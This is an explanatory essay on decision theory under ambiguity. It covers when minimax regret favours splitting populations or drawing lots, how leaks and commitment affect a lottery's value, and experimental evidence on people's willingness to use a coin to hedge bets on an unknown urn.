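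The argument applies only partly to x-pox. Diamond's example has only one good to hand out, so someone must go without. The health agency could give everyone the same treatment but chooses not to. Its best defence is that no one gets a treatment known to be worse at the time of assignment. That defence weakens when the odds are uneven. With the 70% and 30% odds and log welfare, three people in ten get a treatment that everyone agrees is less likely to save them, because the community wants some survivors.

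The calculation can include the objection to unequal treatment by subtracting a fixed amount of welfare from any split, an approach Manski has also studied. In the A/B table, the maximum regret is 3.75 for the split and 6 for A alone. If unequal treatment itself lowers welfare by less than 2.25 per patient, the service should still split, with the same weights, because the loss does not depend on how many patients get B. If the loss is larger, the service should give everyone A. For the school district, the threshold is about 0.42 grades per pupil.

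A shared draw would escape this charge. It gives everyone the same chance beforehand and the same treatment afterwards, so it is fair in both senses, but it puts the whole population at risk of the same mistake. (Whether a single draw lowers worst-case regret at all is disputed.)

Splits may have a political advantage. Manski suggests that when one group wants A for everyone and another wants B, they may find it easier to bargain over a share than over an all-or-nothing choice. They also need to agree only on which states are possible, not on how likely each is. He wonders whether letting people trade their assigned treatments would make splits more acceptable, and cites the American Civil War, when drafted men could hire substitutes. That precedent is not reassuring, because if people thought one treatment was more likely to work, the people who most needed money would tend to end up with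 the other.

### When one person's treatment affects another

All these calculations assume that each person's result depends only on that person's own treatment, so the average payoff of a split is a weighted average of the payoffs from treating everyone alike. This no longer holds when one person's treatment affects another's result. For example, a country that does not know whether driving on the left or the right is safer should not assign half its drivers to each, because each driver's safety depends on which side the others use.

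Manski gives the example of carbon emissions. Governments could diversify in the sense of setting strict limits for some firms and households and loose limits for others. But everyone shares one atmosphere, so the strict and loose limits together produce a single level of warming. Such a policy may be a sensible compromise, but its regret has to be calculated with a climate model, not by averaging the regrets of uniformly strict and uniformly loose limits. Comparing the two groups of emitters also would not show which limit was better for the climate.

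Infectious disease is a less clear-cut case. Cassidy and Manski assume in their tuberculosis model that treating one patient does not change anyone else's risk of infection, which is doubtful for a disease that spreads through the air. Antibiotics for one patient may protect the family of another, so the benefit of treating 60% of patients may be more or less than 60% of the benefit of treating them all. The pandemic example has the same problem, because a state that suppresses the virus may keep importing cases from one that does not.

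A planner can still use minimax regret in such cases by estimating the payoff of every possible share directly and treating each share as a separate option. This requires a model of how the effects spread, which adds its own uncertainty. If no intermediate share works well, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on, the planner can mix only by drawing lots once for everybody.

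## Whether a single draw of lots lowers worst-case regret

A chooser with nothing to divide and only one decision to make has to rely on a single draw, and it isn't obvious that the draw achieves anything. Before the draw, the lottery that picks B with probability 0.375 has an expected regret of 3.75 in both states of the A/B table, compared with a maximum regret of 6 for A alone. After the draw, the chooser holds either A, with a maximum regret of 6, or B, with a maximum regret of 10, and neither maximum is lower than that of choosing A outright.

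The 3.75 is an expected loss. The chooser's actual loss is 0, 6 or 10, depending on the state and the draw. The lottery therefore lowers the largest expected loss from 6 to 3.75 but raises the largest possible loss from 6 to 10. The 3.75 is also correct only if the state does not depend on the outcome of the draw.

### Whether the state can respond to the draw

Suppose a warehouse has two gates and one guard. A thief will try one gate, and if it is unguarded, he will steal goods worth 10 through the first gate or 6 through the second. If option A is to guard the first gate and state 1 is an attempt on that gate, the values of the goods saved are the entries in the A/B table. The owner draws lots and posts the guard at the second gate with probability 0.375.

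A thief who knows these odds but not the result gains nothing by preferring one gate. At the first he can expect to take 0.375 × 10 = 3.75, and at the second 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. But a thief who watches the guard arrive will go to the other gate. The owner then loses 6 whenever the draw picks the first gate and 10 whenever it picks the second, so the expected loss is

0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5.

That is worse than the 6 the owner risks by always guarding the first gate.

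Mastin and colleagues make the same distinction between two versions of the regret game. In the conventional version, the opponent sees the chosen option before picking the state. In theirs, as before, the opponent sees only the weights. They cite security research in which this assumption is realistic, because an attacker can learn a defender's habits over time without knowing where the guards are today.

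In symbols, with q as the weight on B and r(A, s) as A's regret in state s, the two scores are

result hidden: max over s of [(1 − q)·r(A, s) + q·r(B, s)]

result seen: (1 − q)·max over s of r(A, s) + q·max over s of r(B, s).

The second score can never be lower than the first, because the second formula lets the opponent pick a different state for each result of the draw, while the first uses the same state for both.

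| Weight on B | Expected regret, result hidden | Expected regret, result seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 0.375 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 (B alone) | 10 | 10 |

The last column is a weighted average of 6 and 10, so no lottery can bring it below 6. At the weight that minimax regret recommends, the last column is double the middle one. This happens with any two options, because the recommended weight makes the two terms of the sum equal.

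In many cases the result of the draw could leak but probably won't. If the thief sees the guard's post with probability t, the recommended lottery has an expected regret of 3.75(1 − t) + 7.5t, or 3.75(1 + t), which is below 6 as long as t is below 0.6. In general, with two options, the lottery beats the best single option if the chance of a leak is below the smaller of M(A) and M(B) divided by the larger, which here is 6/10. The best weight stays at 0.375 below that point, and above it the owner should always guard the first gate.

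The state can be determined after the draw, as long as it is independent of the result. For example, someone who draws lots today over a decision that depends on tomorrow's weather has an expected regret of 3.75 whether tomorrow is wet or dry, because the draw has no connection to the weather.

### Raiffa's coin

The argument about single draws is older than most work on minimax regret and began with a different question. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown ratio. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. No single probability for red in the other urn can explain this, because it would have to be below one half for them to avoid red and above one half for them to avoid black.

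Howard Raiffa replied in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* the same year. He suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn, the chance of having bet on it is one half. The coin toss turns an unknown chance of winning into a known one, so there is no reason to prefer the known urn or pay extra for it.

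Minimax regret, scored in the standard way, leads to the same conclusion as Raiffa's argument. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn has a maximum regret of one prize. The coin toss and a bet on the known urn both have a maximum expected regret of half a prize, so the rule ranks them equally.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three gaps in Raiffa's argument. Raiffa assumes that people believe the coin removes the uncertainty. He also assumes that they can pick the colour, whereas Ellsberg's questions about the two urns fixed the colour in advance and left nothing to toss for. Finally, he assumes that they will abide by the result, but a person who slightly prefers red may want to toss again after tails. Only the first gap bears on whether a draw lowers worst-case regret.

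### The assumption that order does not matter

Economists mostly sided with Raiffa, partly because the standard mathematical framework agrees with him. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced it in 1963. In their framework an option assigns to each state a lottery with known odds, as if a horse race came first and a spin of a roulette wheel followed. A chooser who randomizes before the race does things in the opposite order, so Anscombe and Aumann added an axiom, *reversal of order*, under which the chooser is indifferent between the two. (Economists call a toss before the state is realized ex ante randomization and a toss afterwards ex post randomization. In those phrases "before" and "after" refer to the state, not to the draw.)

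The axiom makes no difference to someone who maximizes expected payoff, since an average of averages is the same in either order. It matters if the chooser looks at worst cases. *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023) explains why, using a bet that amounts to Raiffa's coin.

| Prize | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10 | $0 |
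| Tails | $0 | $10 |

The bet is on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Each row of the table is therefore an ambiguous bet, but each column offers an even chance of $10, so the bet looks as safe as a plain bet on the coin when read by column. A cautious person might welcome the bet when it is described as using a coin to combine two bets on an unknown urn, yet object to the same bet when it is described as using an unknown urn to combine two bets on a coin. The Anscombe–Aumann framework implicitly adopts the column reading.

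Monet and Vergopoulos build a theory in which one reads along the rows, and the hedged bet is exactly as ambiguous as either bet alone. But they argue that the right order depends on the application, and that the choice is subjective where the facts of a case leave the order open.

### Critics of the assumption

In *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Saito (2011) compares Raiffa's coin with a coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Both offer an even chance of winning for each colour of ball, so they are equally good under reversal of order. But no uncertainty remains after the plain coin lands, whereas after Raiffa's coin lands the person still holds an ambiguous bet. Saito therefore replaces reversal of order with a weaker axiom, which requires indifference only when two lotteries match both state by state and result by result.

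The weaker axiom leads to a formula with a single extra number, δ:

value of a lottery = δ × (worst case of the average) + (1 − δ) × (average of the worst cases).

Here the worst case is the lowest expected payoff under any of the probabilities the person considers possible. If nothing is known about the urn, a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth 0 in the worst case. The average of their payoffs is one half whichever ball is drawn, so Raiffa's coin is worth δ/2. It is as good as the known urn when δ is 1 and worthless when δ is 0. In his 2014 paper, Saito interprets δ as the person's belief that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty, and he treats any value from 0 to 1 as legitimate. The 2011 version also allows negative values, to fit experiments in which some people disliked the coin toss.

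A person is *dynamically consistent* if learning something never makes her want to abandon a plan that she thought best beforehand. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, prove that such a person is indifferent to coin tosses made before the state is realized, even if she is averse to ambiguity, although she may strictly prefer some tosses made afterwards. A simple argument for the first result is that the coin carries no information about the state, so a person who likes A at least as much as B before the toss still does after it. Whichever way the coin lands, she would be at least as happy with A as with the option it selects. If her plans are consistent, she cannot have preferred the toss to A beforehand.

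That reasoning depends on when the chooser learns each outcome, not on when the state is fixed. The ball may already be in the experimenter's closed hand when the coin is tossed. No opponent can then respond to the coin, so the expected regret of Raiffa's bet is one half. But the chooser still sees heads before she sees the ball, so she still ends up holding an ambiguous bet. Much of the disagreement about single draws comes from confusing these two questions of timing.

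A stronger objection holds that tossing a coin makes things worse. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who could bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either. Letting a coin pick the city gives her two unfamiliar cities to think about instead of one, and she still ends up with an ambiguous bet. In their model, a person can make a mental effort to narrow the range of probabilities she takes seriously, and she tailors that effort to the bet. With a lottery, the same effort has to serve for both bets, so the lottery is never better than the better of the two and can be worse. The objection is weaker for the A/B table, where both options depend on the same unknown.

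Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, take a middle position. In their model, Nature settles part of the uncertainty before the person moves and the rest afterwards, so randomizing may remove only some of the ambiguity. We can apply the idea to regret in the warehouse example. Suppose the thief's gang has already settled on one of two plans. Under one, the chance of an attempt on the second gate is between 0 and 0.5, and under the other it is between 0.5 and 1. The thief sees where the guard is and then picks whichever chance within the plan is worst for the owner.

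| Worst expected regret | First plan | Second plan | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B alone | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Lottery with 0.375 on B | 5.625 | 5.625 | 5.625 |

The lottery still lowers worst-case regret, but only from 6 to 5.625, instead of to 3.75. Randomizing could protect the owner against the choice of plan, but not against what the thief does after seeing the guard.

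### What carries over to regret

Nearly all this work concerns ambiguity aversion in general, which economists usually model with payoffs, not regrets. Saito's formula, for instance, extends *maxmin expected utility*, a model of worst-case payoffs. Only some of the results apply equally to regret.

The order of taking the worst case and averaging over the draw matters in the same way for any quantity, which is why the warehouse owner has two scores. The basic appeal of hedging also carries over to regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) states it as an axiom: if two options are equally good, a mix of them is at least as good as either. Stoye used this axiom to characterize minimax regret, and maximin satisfies it too. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) confirms that the axiom holds for regret, and also that a chooser who is indifferent between two options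 need not be indifferent among their mixes.

The mixes in these axioms, however, are averages taken state by state. Stoye (2015), in *Choice theory when agents can randomize*, explicitly uses a reversal-of-order assumption to conclude that the ability to randomize adds every weighted average of the options to the menu. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept all the axioms for minimax regret and still deny that tossing a coin makes the row with 3.75 in both columns available. Splitting a population makes that row available without the assumption.

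Saito's axioms do not carry over to regret unchanged. Under one of them, mixing an option with a sure thing provides no hedge, because a sure thing pays the same in every state. Akita and Nakamura make a similar assumption. This is sensible for payoffs but false for regret, since an option with a constant payoff can have very different regrets in different states, as the school district's existing curriculum does. Mixing the curriculum with the summer programme therefore lowers maximum regret, though a maximin chooser would see no point in the mix, even with reversal of order. So regret gives people a reason to randomize in cases where the usual kind of ambiguity aversion does not.

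The result about dynamic consistency is harder to transfer, because it needs a preference that the chooser holds after the draw. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, minimax regret has no standard version for that stage. The obvious method, updating every possible prior, leaves the set of priors unchanged if every state could have produced the data. A coin toss that is independent of the state is an extreme case, because it gives no information about the state. If the chooser rereads the old table after the draw, A has a maximum regret of 6 and B has 10, and the argument of Eichberger and colleagues holds. If the chooser instead judges the result by the least favourable prior, A and B both have an expected regret of 3.75, so neither result is unwelcome. The minimax-regret rule does not determine which of these two evaluations to use.

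### Three ways to score a lottery

Most work on minimax regret, including Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, evaluates a lottery before the draw. The main argument for this is that it correctly describes the lottery, whose expected loss is 3.75 in both states. The luck of the draws also evens out over many unrelated one-time decisions, as it does over many patients. The weakness is that a rule meant to protect against the worst case then limits only the average loss. An expected loss of 3.75 doesn't protect a chooser who could survive a loss of 6 but not one of 10.

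A second position scores only the option that results. Mixing can then never help, since the average of 6 and 10 exceeds 6. Zollman's *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020) gives the best reason to take this position seriously, although it is mainly about expected payoffs. In its example, a traveller has to book one of two flights, knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and judges each booking by its lowest expected payoff. Under that rule, tossing a coin can be better than either booking. But if a friend tosses the coin and tells her it landed heads, she is worse off by her own standard, though only her knowledge has changed. She would have preferred not to hear the result. It is odd to want to remain ignorant of one's own choice, and under the second position nobody would want to.

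The warehouse example shows the limit of that position. If the owner always guards the first gate, a thief who has learned the pattern will take 6 through the second every time. A lottery whose result stays hidden lowers this to 3.75, and it would be perverse to refuse it just because the guard must end up at one gate or the other. Zollman answers that in cases like this the benefit comes from keeping someone else uncertain, not from being uncertain oneself. A guard who moved by a fixed pattern that no thief could work out would do as well. Poker players similarly let the cards they hold decide when to bluff. This answer preserves the second position for decisions with no opponent, where the lottery's advantage rests entirely on the chooser's wish to be protected in every state at once.

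On the third view, the right score depends on what the chooser believes. Saito's δ can represent that belief. Using it to weight the two regret scores gives 3.75δ + 7.5(1 − δ) for the A/B lottery, which is below 6 only if δ exceeds 0.4. This is the same calculation as for the leak, with δ in place of the chance that the result stays hidden. The similarity suggests checking δ against the facts about whether the state can respond to the draw. If it cannot, a low δ needs some other justification, such as a dislike of holding an ambiguous option. That dislike may be reasonable, but it is a preference, so learning more about the urn or the thief would not correct it.

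The first position is the most convincing if the state cannot depend on the draw and the chooser can bear the loss from either option. In that case, 3.75 is the right number to compare with 6. But 3.75 is an average, so a chooser who wants to limit the loss that actually occurs should take A.

### A test for a real case

A practitioner can usually find out which score applies by asking four questions about the decision.

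1. What determines the state, and could any of it change once the result is known? An illness that a patient already has will not respond to the draw. Competitors, thieves and voters might.
2. If something could change, how likely is that? The lottery is worth using only if the chance is below the smaller of M(A) and M(B) divided by the larger.
3. Could anyone predict the draw, or could it be connected to the state in some other way? Either does the same damage as a leak. Zollman cites the philosophers' problem of a traveller who must choose between Aleppo and Damascus while Death tries to foresee which. If Death can foresee that she will toss a coin but not how it will land, her chance of survival rises from nothing to one half. If Death can also foresee how it will land, the toss is useless.
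4. Is the largest possible loss under the lottery acceptable? With two options this is the larger of M(A) and M(B).

Many responses are not hostile in the way a thief's would be, although the second question presupposes that all are. If a regulator draws lots between two safety standards and publishes the result, firms will adapt to the chosen standard, which may help. The regulator should then include the expected response in the payoffs before calculating regrets.

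The figures below come from applying the test to earlier examples, assuming that one draw decides everything. The dosage example has a single patient and no treatment costs.

| Decision | Best single option | Lottery, result hidden | Lottery, result seen | Largest possible regret of the lottery | Chance of a leak at which the lottery stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-pox, share of people who die | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
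| A/B table | 6 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Summer programme, grades per pupil | 1.3 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.7 | 0.48 |
| Dose 1 or dose 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

In x-pox, the case for a lottery over a single treatment is as strong as it can be. The coin toss does not affect the disease, and since the whole community might die under either treatment, it does not increase the largest possible loss. Splitting the community is better still if it is feasible. The school district has more reason to hesitate. If it enrolled every pupil or none on a single draw, it would risk a loss of 2.7 grades per pupil, about twice what it risks by keeping the existing curriculum. Teachers who disliked the programme might also run it badly if the draw imposed it on them. If the chance of that was above 48%, and they could do as much harm as the worst case allows, the district should keep the existing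 curriculum.

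## Whether to stand by the result of the draw

Suppose the chooser uses the lottery and draws B. The draw is independent of the state, so the regret table doesn't change. B has a maximum regret of 10, while a new lottery with a probability of 0.375 on B has a maximum regret of 3.75. A chooser who reapplies the minimax-regret rule will therefore draw again. If she then draws A, which has a maximum regret of 6, she will draw a third time. As long as she keeps reapplying the rule, she will never keep a result, because both options have a higher maximum regret than a new lottery.

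*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) describes the same loop for a person who uses Raiffa's coin to pick a bet on the unknown urn. She wants to toss again after every result and may end up with the safe bet that the coin was meant to replace.

Drawing again does no harm unless the chooser decides whether to stop based on what she has drawn. If she has to act at noon and goes by her last draw, that draw still picks B with probability 0.375, and her expected regret is still 3.75 in both states. But if she keeps A whenever it comes up and draws again after B, she will end up with A, so her maximum regret is 6.

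Redrawing also does harm if each draw costs money. At a price of 1 per draw she still wants another, because 4.75 is less than either 6 or 10. After three extra draws she has spent 3, which is more than the 2.25 by which the lottery improves on A. Economists call this a *money pump*, because a person pays a fee and ends up where she started. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats immunity to money pumps as one of the less demanding goals for a theory of choices made in stages.

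Decisions with several steps have a similar problem. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) studies a person who uses minimax regret to decide whether to search boxes for a prize. If she can commit, she randomizes once, at the start, over whether to search them all. If she can't, she randomizes again after each empty box, with the probability that suits the number of boxes left, so she may give up before opening them all. Foreseeing this, she may start searching with a higher probability than under commitment, to preserve her later chances of finding the prize, but a search she may abandon is also worth less to begin.

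### What each remedy costs

A chooser who knows that she will not obey the draw has no reason to make it. Bade (2022) models such a chooser in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*. The chooser sticks to her plans when she gets news about the world, but seeing how a coin landed does not change her preferences. Bade proves that such a chooser will randomize only among the options that are best for her without a draw. In the A/B table, she takes A, with a maximum regret of 6.

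The value of being able to hold to the draw is the amount by which the lottery lowers maximum regret compared with the best single option:

value of commitment = (smaller gap)²/(M(A) + M(B)).

This is 36/16, or 2.25, for the A/B table. A chooser should give up no more than that, in money or otherwise, for any of the remedies below.

She can bind herself in advance, for example by having the program that makes the draw also place a non-refundable order. She may have to pay a fee, and she can no longer respond to new information about the state. If she learns before acting that state 2 is the actual state, she will want B whatever the draw picked. A sensible commitment therefore binds her to the result of the draw unless she learns something about the state. Bade makes the same distinction between the two kinds of event.

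Ambiguity-averse people who cannot commit themselves may turn down free information. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi explains this as a trade-off between the value of information, which is positive even under ambiguity, and the value of commitment. This trade-off is easy to avoid with a lottery, because the result of the draw is not evidence about anything. The chooser loses nothing if the result stays in a sealed envelope until it is too late to change course.

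Delegation works in much the same way. Someone else makes the draw and acts on it, and the chooser finds out afterwards. She has to trust that person not to favour one option or leak the result to anyone who could affect the state. The delegate must also refuse new instructions. If the delegate applies the minimax-regret rule to the result instead of carrying it out, the same loop starts again with the delegate.

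The remaining remedy is to treat the plan as settled, which the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 under the name *resolute choice*. It needs no equipment or helper, but a resolute chooser who draws B has to take it, with its maximum regret of 10, even though an option with a maximum regret of 6 is available. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls the psychological feasibility of this a fundamental problem.

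One argument for the reasonableness of resoluteness is that the chooser has learned nothing about the state since she made the plan, so whatever justified the plan still does. Bade shows that the same fact also supports an argument against resoluteness. As the previous section noted, an independent draw gives the chooser no reason to change her ranking of A and B, but to obey the draw willingly she has to prefer whichever option it picks. Bade proves that a person cannot at once be strictly averse to ambiguity, keep to all her plans and have preferences that independent coin tosses leave unchanged.

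Bade's theorem is about preferences that do not depend on the menu, so it does not strictly cover regret, but the dilemma is the same. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, thinks that theorists have exaggerated the conflict between consistency and ambiguity. He argues that consistency should apply to the contingencies a person actually envisages and plans for, and that the conflict disappears once it is defined that way. This is some comfort to a resolute chooser who thought through both results beforehand, but it won't help her much if she draws B and finds that she can't go through with it. For a decision that matters, keeping the result sealed and having a reliable delegate act on it is probably safer than relying on willpower.

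### The sweetening argument

A chooser who can use any mix and stands by the draw is hard to tell apart from someone who maximizes expected value. Under the least favourable prior, A, B and every mix of them have the same expected payoff, so an expected-value maximizer with that prior could pick the same lottery. A small change to the menu can make their choices differ.

Suppose choosing A or B outright adds 0.1 to its payoff. The chooser can take A plus 0.1, B plus 0.1, or the old lottery over plain A and B, and she cannot mix in any other way.

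| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plus 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B plus 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lottery over plain A and B | 6.25 | 2.25 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the lottery, but no expected-value maximizer would, whatever her probabilities. A lottery never has a higher expected payoff than the best option in it, so either plain A or plain B does at least as well as the lottery, and that option with 0.1 added does better than the lottery.

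Critics can call this wasteful, because the lottery always ends in A or B, and the chooser could have had the same option plus 0.1. But to collect the bonus, she would have had to name that option herself. If she could toss her own coin and stand by the result, she would have a lottery over the sweetened options, which is 0.1 better in both states, and she would never choose the plain one. The sweetening argument therefore works only against someone who cannot carry out her own draw. For her, the plain lottery is a commitment device, and she gives up 0.1 to use it. Under the rule, she still chooses the lottery until the bonus reaches 2.25, the value of commitment worked out above. Whether that is wasteful depends on whether one accepts 3.75 as the right score for the lottery.

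The result also depends on the menu. When the only options are the lottery and A plus 0.1, the best available payoff in state 2 falls from 6.1 to 2.25.

| Menu | Maximum regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, A plus 0.1 | 3.85 and 2.15 | A plus 0.1 |
| Lottery, B plus 0.1 | 3.85 and 6.15 | Lottery |
| A plus 0.1, B plus 0.1 | 6 and 10 | A plus 0.1 |
| All three | 3.85, 6 and 10 | Lottery |

A plus 0.1 beats each of its rivals one at a time but loses when both are present. So a regret minimizer doesn't simply prefer the lottery to either sweetened option. A maximin chooser does prefer the lottery in every menu, because its worst expected payoff is 2.25 and that of each sweetened option is 0.1.

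A trader could exploit this if the chooser considers only the current menu. The chooser holds the lottery when all three options are available. The trader withdraws B plus 0.1 and offers to swap the lottery for A plus 0.1 at a fee of 0.5. She accepts, because her maximum regret would be 2.65 with the swap and 3.35 without it. The trader then restores B plus 0.1 and offers the lottery back for another 0.5. She accepts again, because her maximum regret would be 4.35 with the lottery and 6 without it. She now has the lottery she started with and has paid 1. If she had continued to count B plus 0.1 after the trader withdrew it, she would have kept the lottery throughout.

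### Whether options already given up still count

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, examine whether regret should take into account options a person has lost through her own earlier choices. Most economists leave such options out, on the view known as *consequentialism* that a rational person considers only what she can still do. Halpern and Leung reply that people do compare a new job with what they could have had in another career, and that this can make them behave more sensibly.

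Halpern and Leung's example is a student with an exam in two days, who does not know whether it will be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. Studying on both days helps only if the exam is hard, in which case she does much better than her classmates. If the exam is hard and she never studies, she does much worse. Their conditions are met if the first day of play is worth 3, the second day 4, the excellent result 8, and the bad result −7.

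| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Maximum regret, day one | Day two, lost option ignored | Day two, lost option counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 8 | 0 | 7 | no longer possible | no longer possible |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Play both days | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

On the first day, the best plan is to play and then study. Once she has played, she can no longer get the excellent result. If she drops that result from the comparison, the regret of playing again falls from 8 to 3, and she plays again even though she has learned nothing new about the exam. If she keeps it in the comparison, she studies as planned.

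Halpern and Leung prove in general that a regret minimizer who learns nothing about the world and always measures regret against the original list of plans never reverses a preference. Each plan's regret stays the same, so a plan that was best on the full list is still best on a shorter one.

A *sophisticated* student foresees that if she plays on the first day, she will play again on the second, so she rules out the plan of playing and then studying. Of the two plans left, she chooses to study on both days, which has a maximum regret of 7, over playing on both days, which has 8. Her maximum regret would be 5 if she could trust herself to study after playing. Bade's chooser, who takes A because she knows she won't obey the coin, is in the same position.

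But counting lost options does not stop anyone from re-drawing. After the draw, A and B are both still available, so the best payoffs are still 10 and 6, and a fresh lottery still looks better than either option. The theorem does not apply because the chooser learns the result of the draw, even if it gives her no information about the state. Halpern and Leung give a stricter condition for people who learn things along the way. Roughly, a plan's regret beforehand must equal the average of its regrets after each possible piece of news. The A/B lottery fails this condition because its regret is 3.75 before the draw and averages 7.5 afterwards.

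The chooser could meet the condition by allowing that the state might depend on the draw. But then the lottery would have an expected regret of 7.5 beforehand as well, so she would take A without drawing, and would be consistent only because she had rejected the lottery.

Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that, under a few assumptions, only people who maximize expected utility can be consistent over time. Halpern and Leung show that regret minimizers violate one of those assumptions, so the theorem does not rule out consistency for them. They also find sets of beliefs for which a regret minimizer never reverses a preference, but sets of beliefs about a state that is independent of a coin are not among them.

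### Nehring's defence of choices that depend on context

The trader's pump and the student's reversal both arise from a choice that changes when an option disappears. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that such changes can be rational. He starts from a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life has a payoff of −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life has a payoff of 9 if the believer chose the right god, −11 if another god exists and −1 if there is none.

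If a person has no reason to favour any one of 25 faiths, picking one at random has a lower expected payoff than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. When some god exists, the expected payoff of the random pick is −10.2. Picking one faith without drawing lots is no better supported, since it relies on an inflated hope for one god that the evidence does not favour over the others. Nehring concludes that the person should live a secular life.

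Suppose a government now bans every faith but one. Nehring denies that the person must still prefer the secular life. The argument for that preference relied on the other faiths being real alternatives, and they no longer are. Minimax regret behaves this way too. With 25 faiths available, the maximum regret is 19 for the secular life, 20 for any single faith and 19.2 for the random pick, so the rule gives the secular life all the weight. With only one faith left, that faith can beat the secular life by 19 and the secular life can beat the faith by 1, so the rule gives the faith a weight of 95%.

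Nehring accepts that consistency across menus is compelling when people judge which option is *best*. Someone who thinks an apple is the best fruit in a basket that also contains a pear can't think the pear is better than the apple in another basket. But under ambiguity, the chooser has already made all the judgments of that kind she can, and they haven't settled the choice. She then looks for the choice with the most even support from the different probabilities she considers reasonable, given the alternatives. Nehring calls this *robustness*. He regards it as a property of endorsing an option from a particular set, so he sees no reason for it to stay the same when the set changes.

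This is a good answer to someone who finds it absurd that A plus 0.1 wins every pairwise comparison but loses the three-way one. It's less helpful against the trader, because it leaves open which set counts when options come and go during a single decision. Nehring would also reject the menu in the sweetening argument, because he assumes that people can always randomize, if only in their heads, so every menu contains all the mixes of its options.

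His defence does not support minimax regret in particular, either. Under his own proposed rule, the chooser tosses a fair coin between any two options they cannot rank, no matter how much more is at stake on one side. He says this rule is probably too simple.

### What people do when offered a coin

Experiments can examine whether people can randomize in their heads and hold to the result. Kuzmics and colleagues ran theirs at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018 and 2020. Box A held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, which the students saw before the experimenters mixed them. Box B held 100 balls, each green or yellow, but the experimenters did not disclose how many there were of each colour. Each student bet once, on white from box A, green from box B or yellow from box B, and won $10 if a ball of that colour was drawn.

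A bet on white wins 49% of the time. Using Raiffa's coin to pick between green and yellow wins 50% of the time. Some groups could choose this as a fourth bet, labelled as a coin flip. One of the students would toss the coin after the balls had been drawn and shown, and the experimenters would set the bet accordingly. For these groups, the coin dominates the bet on white, because it gives a better chance of winning whatever is in box B.

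Some groups also watched short videos before betting. One video explained that the coin bet wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The other explained that once the coin has landed, heads or tails, the chance of winning is unknown. Both reminded the students that white wins 49% of the time, and neither recommended a bet. In the groups without the coin option, an extra video suggested imagining a coin toss, and the other two videos referred to that imaginary coin.

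| Group | Students | White | Green | Yellow | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coin option, no video | 58 | 45% | 41% | 14% | – |
| No coin option, ball-by-ball video | 44 | 27% | 55% | 18% | – |
| No coin option, both videos | 60 | 58% | 28% | 13% | – |
| Coin option, no video | 54 | 37% | 26% | 11% | 26% |
| Coin option, ball-by-ball video | 48 | 29% | 2% | 2% | 67% |
| Coin option, toss-by-toss video | 44 | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
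| Coin option, both videos | 56 | 23% | 13% | 9% | 55% |

Without videos, the coin option made little difference to the share who bet on white (37% against 45%, p = 0.40). After both videos, 23% took the dominated bet when the coin was on offer and 58% when it was not (p < 0.001). Kuzmics and colleagues planned the experiment's other main tests in advance but thought of this comparison only after seeing the data.

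The videos contained no new facts about the odds, so if they changed choices, some students had not fully understood the bets. The evidence that choices changed is strong when the coin was available (p = 0.007 for both videos against none) and weak when it was not (p = 0.14). After both videos, most choices fit standard models of ambiguity aversion. People avoid the unknown box when they have no hedge, and most of them stop betting on white when someone else guarantees them a hedge. Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that up to 35% of the students, the difference between 58% and 23%, would want a randomizing device because they cannot create and commit to random choices to their own satisfaction. The 23% who bet on white despite the coin do not fit any of these models, including those in which the order of the coin flip and the ball draw matters.

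The experiment provides much less evidence about regret, because minimax regret and maximin favour the same choices. Measured in chance of winning, the maximum regret is 0.51 for white, 1 for green and for yellow, and 0.5 for the coin. Minimax regret therefore favours white without the coin and the coin when it is available, as does maximin. The two rules would lead to different choices if the prizes were unequal, like the 10 and 6 in the A/B table, and students could choose the odds of the draw.

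The students also never had to stand by a draw. The coin was tossed last and the experimenters acted on the result, so nobody held a bet on green without yet knowing the ball's color. The experiment therefore tested delegation, which did fairly well.

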